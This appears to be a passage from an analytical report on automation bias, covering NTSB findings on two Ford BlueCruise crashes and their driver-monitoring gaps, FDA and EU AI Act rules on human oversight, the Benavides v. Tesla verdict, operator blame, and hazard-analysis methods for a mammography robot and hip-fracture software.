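A new US standard, which most new cars must meet by September 2029, is much more demanding. Emergency braking must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, it must activate, but the standard does not specify how much it must slow the car.

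Braking too late to avoid a crash could still save lives. The NTSB calculated that if a car travelling at 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph. According to crash research cited in the report, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

### Glances that reset the timer

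In addition to the manual, Ford used a driver monitoring system to keep drivers attentive. A camera on top of the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car alerts them. If they still don't look back, the alerts become more urgent, and the car eventually brakes to about 6 mph or a complete stop.

However, looking at the road for only 0.2 seconds resets the five-second timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2 seconds would never get an alert, despite watching the road only 4% of the time.

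The San Antonio driver's last five seconds show how this worked in practice:

| Where he was looking | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total, or at most 0.4 seconds according to another passage of the report. The software rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was shorter than two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends for the design of in-car devices, so limiting single glances to that length would not have caught the problem either.

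The system had already alerted him twice for longer glances, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The second alert and the gaze data imply that he was looking away for at least 8 of the 12 seconds in which he could have seen the Honda.

The second alert came early enough to be useful, when the Honda was still about 270 metres away. If the driver braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, he had more than five seconds to react before he needed to start braking. No stronger alert followed, so he probably looked up, but not for long enough to recognize that the Honda was stationary. The monitor counted any look at the road as a return of attention, much as Tesla's system accepted a nudge of the steering wheel.

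Euro NCAP's current criteria for its top ratings are stricter. The car must give an alert after three seconds of looking away, and when shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count. Under these rules, the San Antonio driver would have received the second alert at least two seconds earlier, and none of his looks at the road in the last five seconds would have reset the count. We cannot know whether he would have responded differently, but the monitor would not have classified his behavior as attentive.

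The NTSB says he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That figure appears to include all of the glance that set off the first alert, although most of that glance came before the 30 seconds began. Without the earlier portion, the recorded glances still total at least 10 seconds.

### A phone that counted as the road

The Philadelphia driver also received an alert, 26 seconds before the crash. Throughout the last five seconds, the monitor recorded her eyes on the windshield and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a picture taken by the same camera two seconds before impact shows her left hand at the top of the steering wheel, wrapped around a dark, straight-edged object that looks like a phone.

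Investigators tested whether the monitor could distinguish looking at a phone held there from looking at the road. In November 2024, at a Ford facility in Michigan, they used a parked car of the same model and matched the seat, steering wheel and driver's posture to the picture. A volunteer looked at a series of targets while a screen showed how the monitor classified each look.

| What the volunteer looked at | How the monitor classified it |
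|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, with no phone | Instruments |
| Phone held upright | Front windshield |
| Phone held sideways | Front windshield |
| Markers low on the windshield | Front windshield |
| Markers just below the windshield | Instruments, except that one of six looks alternated between the two |

The monitor tracked the direction of the volunteer's eyes fairly accurately. But the camera faces the driver from the top of the steering column, so it cannot see an object between the wheel and the windshield. A phone held there is in almost the same direction as the road, and the monitor classified looking at either one as looking at the windshield.

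The test used one volunteer, three inches taller than the Philadelphia driver, and one phone in a parked car. It shows that a driver could use a phone this way without getting an alert, but not how often drivers do. It also does not prove that the Philadelphia driver was reading a phone. Phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine her phone for other activity.

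Fixing this flaw might not have prevented the Philadelphia crash. Ford designed the monitor to detect distraction, not drunkenness or drowsiness, and an impaired driver can face the road with open eyes and still fail to react.

### The speed in the work zone

Ford also had a system, intelligent adaptive cruise control, that could have limited the car's speed. It reads speed-limit signs with the camera, checks them against a map and adjusts the car's speed. But BlueCruise worked without it, and drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit.

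The NTSB inferred that it was off in Philadelphia because 72 mph is more than 20 mph above the work zone's 45 mph limit. This assumes that the camera had read the signs. The car's map still showed the normal limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed speeds up to 75 mph. The inference is reasonable because the signs were clearly visible and the software gives the camera priority over the map, but the car did not record the data needed to confirm it.

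Even with the system on and reading the signs correctly, she could have approached the stopped cars at 65 mph. NTSB concluded that at 45 mph, the car would have been more likely to warn her sooner or reduce the force of the crash. She would also have had three more seconds to see the Elantra.

### Gaps in the crash data

US rules do not require cars to store data about partial automation, so much of this evidence exists only because Ford chose to record it. Investigators needed Ford's help to find out whether BlueCruise had been on. Neither car recorded whether the intelligent cruise control was on. Ford suggested that a loss of power might explain the missing sensor data in San Antonio, but the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived.

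Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB contacted the company. Manufacturers must report serious crashes to NHTSA if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, but they can report only the crashes they know about.

In the national figures for July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 such crashes, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data its cars transmitted. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed, so they were poorly suited to finding crashes. The difference is therefore weak evidence of which company's system is safer.

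To estimate how often drivers catch the system's misses, a manufacturer would also need to count the times the car failed to respond to a stopped vehicle and the driver braked or steered around it.

Since July 2022, the European Union has required new car models to record the status of their safety systems before a crash, and since July 2024 it has required this of all new cars. In the US, NHTSA planned to consider similar rules but dropped the plan in 2025.

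### Probable causes

The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to the Ford driver's failure to respond to the Honda because of overreliance on the automation and distraction, probably by the navigation display. It said the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda also contributed, as did the Honda's position in the road, which may have been due to its driver's impairment.

The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. NTSB linked the distraction to her overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. Her speed also contributed to the crash, as did Ford's failure to properly integrate its speed-limiting system with BlueCruise.

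The evidence of overreliance is stronger in the San Antonio crash. That driver had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and shown that he understood BlueCruise. Investigators could not interview the Philadelphia driver and do not know how much she had used the system. Alcohol alone might explain why she did not react, although holding a phone where it would not trigger a warning from the driver monitor suggests that she was leaving the driving to the car.

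Unlike the Volvo test-track drivers who saw the obstacle but left it to the car, these drivers seem not to have noticed the danger. The San Antonio driver had barely looked at the road, and the Philadelphia driver was probably looking at a phone. Better monitoring could help drivers like these, but it would do less for someone who sees the danger and waits for the car to brake.

### Recommendations

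NTSB made six new recommendations:

- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for partial automation that cover known limitations, maximum speeds, ways to keep drivers engaged and the use of other safety systems alongside it.
- NHTSA should require new cars with partial automation to notify the manufacturer automatically of crashes that it must report.
- NHTSA should require these cars to record whether the automation was available and in use, what alerts the driver received and whether any systems had faults.
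- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that responds to repeated short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone in front of it and gives alerts soon enough to keep glances short.
- Ford should make the same improvements to driver monitoring in its new vehicles.
- Ford should change BlueCruise in new vehicles so that emergency braking is always on and the intelligent cruise control prevents excessive speeding.

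It also repeated an earlier call for NHTSA to require technology that can detect a drunk driver and prevent or limit use of the car. Congress had told the Department of Transportation to issue a rule on this by November 2024, but the department missed the deadline.

The monitoring and speed changes address weaknesses that probably mattered in these crashes. Keeping emergency braking on would not have changed either crash, because it was already on. The recommendations do not specifically include having Ford change the 65 mph rule or tell owners about it, although the federal guidelines could cover both. The changes to BlueCruise and driver monitoring would apply only to new vehicles, so existing cars would keep the same weaknesses unless Ford chose to update them.

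### Ford's response

Ford said in a statement to CarPro that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol impairment was "a key factor in these incidents". The company promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration".

The first claim is partly fair. Investigators ruled out mechanical defects in both cars, and the report does not attribute either car's failure to brake to a broken part. But a system can contribute to a hazard while working as designed, and the probable causes include the car's inability to respond in one crash and Ford's design in the other.

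In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol, while in San Antonio the driver of the stopped car was impaired. A vehicle may be stopped on the road for many reasons, including a breakdown, and the Ford and its driver need to be able to respond whatever the reason.

Fortune (2026) describes a Ford commercial shown at the board's hearing, in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed while talking to children in the back. Her behavior contradicts the manual's instruction to watch the road at all times, although there is no evidence that either driver had seen the commercial.

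According to CBT News, the board concluded that the crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise. NHTSA said at the time that it had three pending investigations into BlueCruise and would review the recommendations.

In letters dated April 14, NTSB (2026) asked Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation to explain within 90 days what they had done or planned to do. It is unclear whether Ford has replied or changed either system in response.

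## How law and liability divide responsibility for the error

The NTSB put the driver's failure to respond first among the causes of each Ford crash, but it does not decide who pays for the harm or which products need a regulator's review. Legislators, regulators and courts do, and their decisions often depend on who was supposed to catch the error. If a rule makes a doctor or driver responsible for catching it, a wrong output can count as advice the person should have rejected rather than a product failure, even if no one has tested whether people can catch such errors.

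### When clinical software is not a medical device

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support software from the US legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and can require companies to get its clearance or approval before selling one. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, the agency explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

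- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
- Its developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the software.

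Mammography software analyses images, so it is a device no matter how carefully readers check its output. For software that works from a patient's records, the independent-review condition can determine whether it is a device. FDA recommends that developers identify the data the software uses, describe in plain language how it works and how well it did in testing, and show when a patient's data are missing or unusual.

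Two of FDA's examples show how much this information matters. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks depression treatments, both using a database of clinical studies. The chemotherapy program can be exempt because it identifies the full study reports and the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. FDA's reasoning does not depend on how often doctors follow a wrong ranking, so the two programs would be classified differently even if they put the same number of patients at risk.

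There are good reasons for an exemption like this. A doctor cannot check a recommendation without knowing its basis, and regulating every drug-interaction reminder as a device would be excessive. The government can also bring exempt software back under regulation if it finds the software reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

Giving doctors the basis for a recommendation does not ensure that they catch errors. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, doctors gave up right answers far more often when a source seemed to support the assistant's wrong one. The FDA says that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". A test that included wrong recommendations would measure whether doctors catch them, but the FDA does not specifically ask for one.

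### What FDA changed in 2026

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. The 2022 and 2026 versions both warn about automation bias but differ in what they treat as a cause of it.

In the 2022 version of its guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), FDA wrote that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and warned that urgency makes the bias worse. Software that gave a specific answer or supported an urgent decision therefore failed the condition about supporting a professional's judgment.

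In 2026 FDA dropped the statement about single answers. Software that gives a single answer still fails that condition, but FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. FDA now considers urgency under the independent-review condition, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). The table shows the practical effect.

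| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of treatment options, with their basis | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
| Score for long-term heart risk, from ordinary clinical data | Device | Device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements |
| The same score for the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
| Sepsis alarm | Device | Device |

FDA was right to drop the general claim about single answers, because the evidence is mixed. The Hamburg diversion scenario gave some support to the idea that a finished recommendation narrows what people consider. But the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong diagnoses far more often when GPT-4 gave them a list of five than when it gave them one. That result is also a reason to doubt the favourable treatment of lists, which FDA kept.

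The exception for single recommendations depends on whether a single recommendation is clinically appropriate, but, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out, FDA does not explain how a developer should judge this. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, although doctors can often choose between several. A developer can also meet the condition for typical patients while the software misleads doctors with inappropriate recommendations for unusual ones.

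FDA's remaining claim, that urgency increases automation bias, seems plausible, and Rosbach and colleagues' mixed results on time pressure partly support it. The guidance cites only a 2004 conference paper for the claim, and *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by lawyers at Cooley, criticizes the agency for this. However, having time does not guarantee a good check. The physicians in the trial with planted errors had more than 12 minutes per case, and the errors still lowered their scores.

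### The EU rule that names automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, keeps the software regulated and requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically.

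Making providers responsible for oversight is better than assuming that it will work, but awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Teaching Skitka's students about the bias only partly helped, and the physicians in the planted-error trial had all received AI training. A provider could satisfy the wording with a warning in the manual, so the requirement's effect depends largely on whether regulators ask for evidence that people catch errors.

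Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes some police uses of face recognition. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Williams case shows that a second check adds little if both people rely on the same poor image.

The original Act applied these duties from August 2, 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties until December 2027 at the latest for the first group and August 2028 at the latest for the second. The amended Act gives the date that applies to each system.

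### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was booking a flight over the phone when he dropped the phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at about 60 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

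McGee was driving at 62 mph in a 45 mph zone. According to Expert Institute, he had pressed the accelerator to go faster, which disabled the cruise control's braking. Tesla instructed drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways with no stop signs or cross traffic, but the car let him use it on a two-lane county road.

The car had also locked McGee out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned it, including once on that drive. He could turn it back on each time by shifting into park and then back into drive. That is nearly eight lockouts a month, compared with about one per driver in the month-long IIHS study of 14 Tesla drivers, although the cars and distances differed. The lockouts support Tesla's argument that McGee was unusually careless. They also support the case against Tesla, because they suggest that the car had repeatedly detected that he was not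 supervising it.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that the car's design was defective in three ways:

- It let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, when Tesla could have restricted it by location (geofencing).
- It judged attention by the driver's hands on the wheel, without a camera to watch the driver.
- It did not brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane.

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom allowed these claims to go to trial. She reasoned that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She also noted that drivers might find it hard to find Autopilot's risks in the manual on the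 car's touchscreen.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla owed only its share of the compensatory damages but all of the punitive damages.

| Damages | Jury's award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Punitive | $200 million | $200 million |
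| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

McGee had settled separately for an undisclosed sum. Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reports.

### Tesla's arguments against the verdict

In a motion filed later that month, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had admitted that it would not have happened if he had paid attention, and Tesla said he had not read its warnings. The company also said tests showed that none of the most advanced 2019 cars could have avoided a crash at his speed.

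This is a good answer to the claim about emergency braking, but not to the claim about geofencing, because if the car had blocked Autopilot on that road, it would not have needed to detect the Tahoe. Tesla replied to the geofencing claim that industry standards did not call for it and that only one other system, a hands-free one, used it in 2019. Without Autopilot, McGee might still have dropped his phone and crashed, but he might also have been less willing to take his eyes off the road.

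Tesla also warned that the verdict would discourage manufacturers from adding safety features, since any of them may encourage a few reckless drivers. This concern is serious for features that clearly save lives, but less persuasive for partial automation, because insurance data provide little evidence that it prevents crashes.

In February 2026 Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending in August.

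The punitive damages seem more likely to be overturned than the finding of liability. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they have no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible, but a company can behave recklessly even if someone else is more to blame for the crash. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Tesla's stronger argument is that a state appeals court found in 2025 that nearly identical evidence in another Autopilot case did not meet this standard.

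Tesla also argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the company's share of the compensatory damages, which would limit them to about $128 million and reduce the total to about $170 million. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

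### The overridden system in Katy, Texas

The drivers in Key Largo and Katy both pressed the accelerator, but the evidence that they relied on the automation is very different. In Key Largo, McGee testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision, although his foot had disabled some of its braking. In Katy, the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving and was going more than 70 mph on a residential road with a 30 mph limit when his 2025 Model 3 hit the house, according to *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026).

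These preliminary findings support Tesla's account that the driver's action caused the crash, but they do not explain why he pressed the pedal. If he pressed it deliberately or mistook it for the brake, the same crash could have happened in a car with no automation. If he was confused about whether he or the software was in control, the design of the controls may have contributed. All of these explanations are possible without a wrong decision by the software, so the fact that the driver had turned the system on does not by itself make the crash evidence of automation bias.

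### Operators who absorb the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish popularized the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. By taking the blame, the person protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

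In 2024 Tom Lawton and colleagues warned that doctors could become "liability sinks" for AI. If a doctor follows a wrong recommendation, the patient can sue the doctor or the hospital, and the developer can argue that the doctor made the final decision. The doctor may then be liable for an error that came from software nobody in the hospital could inspect.

The argument against holding the operator responsible is strongest when the operator had no workable way to check the output. A driver may have less than a second to start braking, and a doctor may not know that hospital software queried a language model only about a lung nodule. Neither would have a realistic chance of catching the error, even if named as the final check.

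The Key Largo crash fits the argument less well, because McGee could easily have prevented it by watching the road and the jury still ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. But one verdict does not show that courts usually divide blame this way. The jury found Tesla not at fault in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking.

Blame can also change how operators respond to the next output. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. The paper also describes doctors who risk a reputation for overprescribing if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from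 opioids.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that an operator thinks an output has a probability *p* of being wrong. Following a wrong output has a personal cost *F*, and rejecting a right one has a personal cost *R*. An operator who cares only about avoiding blame will follow the output when *p* is below:

threshold = *R* / (*F* + *R*)

If the operator's penalty for rejecting a right output is three times the penalty for following a wrong one, the operator follows any output with less than a 75% chance of being wrong. If the penalties are reversed, the threshold is 25%, and the operator rejects an output that is 70% likely to be right. Most professionals also care about the patient or the public, which reduces the effect. Still, a hospital that makes doctors justify every disagreement with the software should expect them to disagree less often, even when they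 have good reason to.

### When it is fair to hold operators responsible

Some operators have a workable way to check the system's output but fail to use it. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when a person follows the system without looking at readily accessible evidence against it, and strong automation bias when the person has taken in that evidence and follows the system anyway.

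Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak automation bias in high-stakes work as negligence, because the operator had a duty to check and could have done so. This seems to describe the pilots in the false-fire trial and McGee, who needed only to look up to check. In strong automation bias, the operator treats the system's judgment as more authoritative than the evidence, and can justify the decision only by saying that the system is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this justification is inadequate, because the person was included to judge the particular case.

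Their account also limits blame. Evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the right expertise could recognize that it contradicts the system's output. It does not count if poor design or an unreasonable workload makes it impractical to obtain. They would not classify an error as automation bias if the operator had no time to check.

Some people follow AI advice against their own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a game in which participants judged whether another player would cooperate before deciding whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did when an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Gaube and colleagues, however, found that labelling advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to physicians. The findings may differ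 because the tasks and participants were so different.

It is harder to tell when following the system is a fault. Jovchevski and colleagues classify the 38 correct answers that pathology experts abandoned in Rosbach's experiment as strong automation bias. But the AI made these experts more accurate on average. An expert who sensibly gives weight to a better estimator will sometimes abandon a right answer, and can tell which ones were right only in hindsight. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's actual abilities justify, however unsure the person feels. That definition is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing how reliable the system is on similar cases, which a single bad outcome cannot establish.

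Operators deserve more blame when they ignore a known limitation. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on too few people with irregular incomes, judges such an applicant creditworthy, and rejects the application because the system usually works. The officer had a specific reason to doubt the score but followed it anyway.

### Fault adds up to 100%, but prevention does not

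The jury assigned 67% of the legal responsibility for the crash to McGee and 33% to Tesla. These percentages don't measure each party's chance of preventing the crash, because shares of fault must add up to 100% even if each party could have prevented it. McGee would almost certainly have prevented the crash by watching the road. If the plaintiffs were right, Tesla could also have prevented it by blocking Autopilot on that road or making the lockout last longer.

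A court can correctly find that a driver could have prevented a crash without learning much about how to prevent the next one. Suppose a system fails to handle a stop sign 1,000 times and drivers catch 990 of the failures. A court could fairly blame each of the ten drivers who crashed, but if nothing changes, the next 1,000 failures will lead to about ten more crashes. If the manufacturer blocks the system on roads where 900 of those failures would occur, equally careful drivers will miss about one of the remaining 100. Some people would crash while driving manually on the blocked roads, which would reduce the benefit.

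Blame can help prevent harm if it changes what people do, but the accountability experiments with students and pilots gave mixed results. Many drivers look away from the road even though they risk their own lives by doing so. A large verdict may have more effect on a manufacturer, which can change the design for every driver at once.

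## Putting the operator into the hazard analysis

A manufacturer can find some dangerous designs before it sells a product by doing a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could lead to harm. Many older methods concentrate on parts that break. They are less useful when every part works as intended and the danger depends on what a person does next, as with the 65 mph rule in Ford's cruise control.

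*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) looks for both kinds of problem in MammoBot, a research prototype for breast screening. Some women, including many wheelchair users, cannot hold the positions that a mammogram requires, and staff cannot hold them in place because of the radiation. MammoBot supports the patient with two robotic arms. It estimates her posture with heat sensors, plans how to move the arms and measures the force on her body. The radiographer approves each plan and triggers the X-ray exposure.

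The team worked with radiographers, engineers, lawyers and a spinal injuries charity. They drew the procedure as a flow chart with eight main steps, from starting the robot to releasing the patient, then analysed it with two methods.

### Faults in the robot's steps

The team examined the robot using SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). SHARD adapts HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Study), a method from the 1960s in which a team uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to identify how a design could go wrong. SHARD has five guide words for computer systems: omission, commission, early, late and value. Analysts apply them to each step and record the possible causes, the effects, any existing protection and a recommended change. Stefanakos and colleagues also rated each problem as High, Medium, Low or Annoyance, according to how severe and immediate the harm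 could be.

These are the entries for the step in which the robot estimates the patient's posture:

| Guide word | What goes wrong | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The robot detects no posture | Annoyance |
| Commission | It detects the wrong posture | High |
| Early | It makes the estimate before the patient is still | Medium |
| Late | It takes too long | Annoyance |
| Value | It gets angles or heights wrong | High |

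The same guide word applies to a missing posture and a missing mark on a mammogram, but the missing mark is far more dangerous. A missing posture is only an annoyance because the system notifies the radiographer, who can position the patient manually. A missing mark looks exactly like a correct decision not to mark anything, so the person reading the mammogram doesn't know that an output is missing.

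The team also rated a false fault alarm as an annoyance, since it stops the arms unnecessarily. That rating is reasonable for a single alarm, but repeated false alarms can lead to alarm fatigue. The paper elsewhere lists alarm fatigue as a possible cause of two errors rated High: skipping warnings when the robot starts up and ignoring warnings that the posture estimate is uncertain. Analysts using SHARD consider one deviation at a time, so they can easily miss harm that builds up through repetition.

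### Errors by radiographers and patients

To examine the people, the team used STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts define the accidents they want to prevent and map who or what controls each process. They then look for unsafe control actions, work out why each might happen and write requirements to prevent it. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, list four types of unsafe control action:

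- A person or machine does not take a necessary action.
- They take an action that creates a hazard.
- They take a safe action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- They stop an action too soon or continue it for too long.

Stefanakos and colleagues found 35 unsafe actions linked to particular steps of the procedure, and seven general errors that could happen at any step. The table shows some of the 35.

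| Person | Unsafe action | Possible cause | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographer | Accepts the posture estimate before the patient is still | Too much trust in the automation | High |
| Radiographer | Approves a motion plan without reviewing its safety margins | Incomplete review | High |
| Radiographer | Triggers the X-ray before checking that the posture is stable | Rushed work | High |
| Patient | Does not say that she is uncomfortable | Fear or difficulty communicating | High |
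| Patient | Moves before the robot has returned to its rest position | Misunderstanding of the procedure | Medium |

Separating the two roles is useful because they need different remedies. Radiographers can learn the robot's habits, but a patient would meet it only about once every three years. For patients, the team recommends simple instructions and an easy way to stop the robot.

The two methods sometimes led to the same hazard by different routes. With SHARD, the team found that the X-ray could happen too early if a safety lock failed. With STPA, they found that a rushed radiographer could trigger it too early. Their solution to both problems keeps the X-ray locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. If the sensors and the lock work, a rushed radiographer cannot trigger the X-ray too early.

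### Why human confirmation is a weak remedy for automation bias

Automation bias is one of the seven general errors. The recommended change is "Require human confirmation", but the person confirming would be the one whose judgment the bias affects. Prompts to verify did not help Skitka's students, and an operator could easily start clicking a confirmation button without checking. It would be better to make the radiographer record something that requires looking at the patient, or to have a separate sensor check the posture. The paper does list independent monitoring as a way to detect the problem.

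The team rated automation bias as Medium but rated several errors it could cause as High. A single rating for the bias means little because the harm depends on which wrong output the radiographer accepts.

Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that they used expert opinion to analyse a model of the procedure and did not observe a working clinic. Their ratings cover severity but not how often each error would happen. They treat the new requirements as a starting point for testing, not as proof that the robot is safe.

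A machine-learning system can also fail for reasons that can't be seen in the clinic. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to learning systems and found that 29 modelled only how the system operates, not how its developers built it. If a posture model had learned from too few people in wheelchairs, for example, an analysis of the clinic might identify "wrong posture" as a hazard without tracing it to the training data.

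### Bowtie diagrams

A bowtie diagram has an event in the middle, such as fuel overflowing from a tank, in which people lose control of a hazard. Threats that could cause the event are on the left, its consequences are on the right, and barriers are on the lines connecting them to the event.

*Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) argues that "human error" is usually too vague to be a threat in a bow-tie diagram. In its example, the threat is overfilling a tank with petrol. One barrier combines an alarm with an operator who responds to it. An operator who fails to respond weakens that barrier, while clear alarms, defined responses and good supervision strengthen it.

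They also require any barrier that relies on a response, whether from a person or a device, to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. The barrier must also be effective, independent and auditable. Training does not qualify, because it cannot stop an overflow by itself. A doctor's check of an AI result qualifies only if the doctor can notice an error and has the time and authority to change the decision.

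*Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications* (Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues, 2024) uses a bowtie to analyse the causes and consequences of automation bias in clinical software. It proposes measures to prevent the bias during design and limit its effects after deployment, and calls for research to measure how well they work. Such an analysis is a useful collection of remedies, but a bowtie for a particular product would be more informative with a specific event in the middle, such as "doctor sends home a patient with a broken hip", and automation bias shown as something that weakens the doctor's check. Manton and colleagues object to general bowties about human error because the consequences depend on the situation, and the same is true of automation bias.

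SHARD is good for finding wrong outputs, STPA for finding unsafe responses to them, and a bowtie for showing which barriers remain. None of them gives the acceptance rate, which is the share of outputs of a given kind that operators act on. Specialists in human reliability analysis estimate how often people make errors, but *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework* notes that human-factors methods rarely link directly to hazards in the whole system.

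### A worked hazard log

A hazard log can combine these approaches. Suppose a group of hospitals uses software to look for fractures in 10,000 hip X-rays a year. A panel beside each X-ray shows "Fracture" or "No fracture found", with a confidence percentage. An emergency doctor examines the patient, looks at the X-ray and the panel, and decides whether the patient can go home. A radiologist reviews every X-ray the next day.

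The log below applies four guide words to the software's output. In every case the patient has a broken hip, and walking on it could make the injury much worse.

| | Omitted | Wrong | Late | Wrong but confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Fails to analyse the X-ray | Misses a faint fracture | Finds the fracture after 50 minutes | Misses a faint fracture |
| What the doctor sees | "No fracture found" | "No fracture found (60%)" | "Analysing" | "No fracture found (98%)" |
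| Independent evidence | X-ray and examination | Mainly the examination | X-ray and examination | Mainly the examination |
| Time to check | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes, with pressure to free the bed | 10 minutes |
| Likely response | Takes the message as a real result | Looks again or orders a CT scan | Decides without the result | Sends the patient home |
| Remaining barrier | Radiologist's review | Radiologist's review | Radiologist's review, or an alert when the result arrives | Radiologist's review, if done before seeing the message |
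| Test | Make the analysis fail on known fractures | Show known misses at 60% | Delay correct results | Show the same misses at 98% |

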